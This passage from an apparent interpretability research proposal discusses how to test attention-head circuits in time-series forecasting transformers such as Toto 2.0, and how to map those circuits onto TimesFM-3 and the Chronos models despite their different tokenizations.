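The random sets must exclude the circuit's heads because a large circuit can fill much of a layer, so a random set from the same layers can overlap with it heavily. In one language model studied in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating a large group of heads destroyed 97.1% of the tested ability. A random set matched by layer destroyed 90.5%, but it shared 222 heads with the group. A set of the same size drawn from the remaining heads destroyed 2.9%. Some layers of a small forecaster may have too few heads left to form such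 a set, and the test should then use smaller circuits.

After training on synthetic series, the researcher would test the circuit on real ones with a clear daily cycle. They could choose settings such as $\lambda$ on GIFT-Eval, then run the final test on BOOM, which contains software measurements, and TIME, a newer benchmark that Khwaja and colleagues describe as resistant to contamination. Real series have no known alternative future, so $d$ would have to be the difference between the full model's forecasts for the clean and corrupted series. The researcher would corrupt each series by moving its last eight hours to the front.

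### From Toto to another family

TimesFM-3 is the natural next target because its design is very similar to Toto 2.0's. The same series, behaviours and loss would work, and $W$ can connect models with different numbers of components.

A failure of the mapping would be hard to interpret without a case where it should succeed. Datadog's fine-tuned version of its largest Toto 2.0 model provides one, because its heads should still correspond to those of the base model. A matrix that links each component to itself should therefore predict the circuit well. If that matrix works and the learned one fails, the problem is in how the learned matrix was trained. If both work, and the mapping also works between two sizes of Toto but not from Toto to TimesFM-3, the failure more likely reflects a difference between the model families.

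### What different tokens would break

The original Chronos would be a harder target because it would receive the same history as 480 tokens instead of 15, with yesterday's value 96 tokens back instead of three. The method would still run, because $W$ uses one score per component regardless of the number of tokens. The loss would go back to KL divergence, since Chronos outputs probabilities over a vocabulary of 4,096 bins, according to Mishra. Both runs should receive the same earlier values at each forecast step, or one early error would change all the later ones.

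The main difficulty is that some components in one model would have no counterpart in the other. To find a matching stretch, Chronos may need heads that gather neighbouring values into one token. Toto doesn't need such heads because its patches already group neighbouring values, so its scores may contain no information about them. $W$ could still learn to keep those heads open for every behaviour, but the prediction would then depend little on Toto's circuit, and shuffling Toto's scores would make it only slightly worse.

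$W$ can also link an MLP block to an attention head, which is useful because Kim and Kim found that token size affects which of the two makes a property readable. But a successful prediction would then show only that one component's importance predicts the other's. The two might still do different jobs, and the researcher would have to patch both on the same series to find out.

Testing Chronos-Bolt would help locate the point of failure. Its patches hold 16 values, so a day fills exactly six of them, and the eight-hour shift still moves the data by whole patches. If the mapping from Toto works for Chronos-Bolt but fails for Chronos, single-value tokens would be a likely cause, because the two Chronos models share a developer and a layout. Their training objectives also differ, so a small Chronos that uses patches but keeps the original objective would be a better test.
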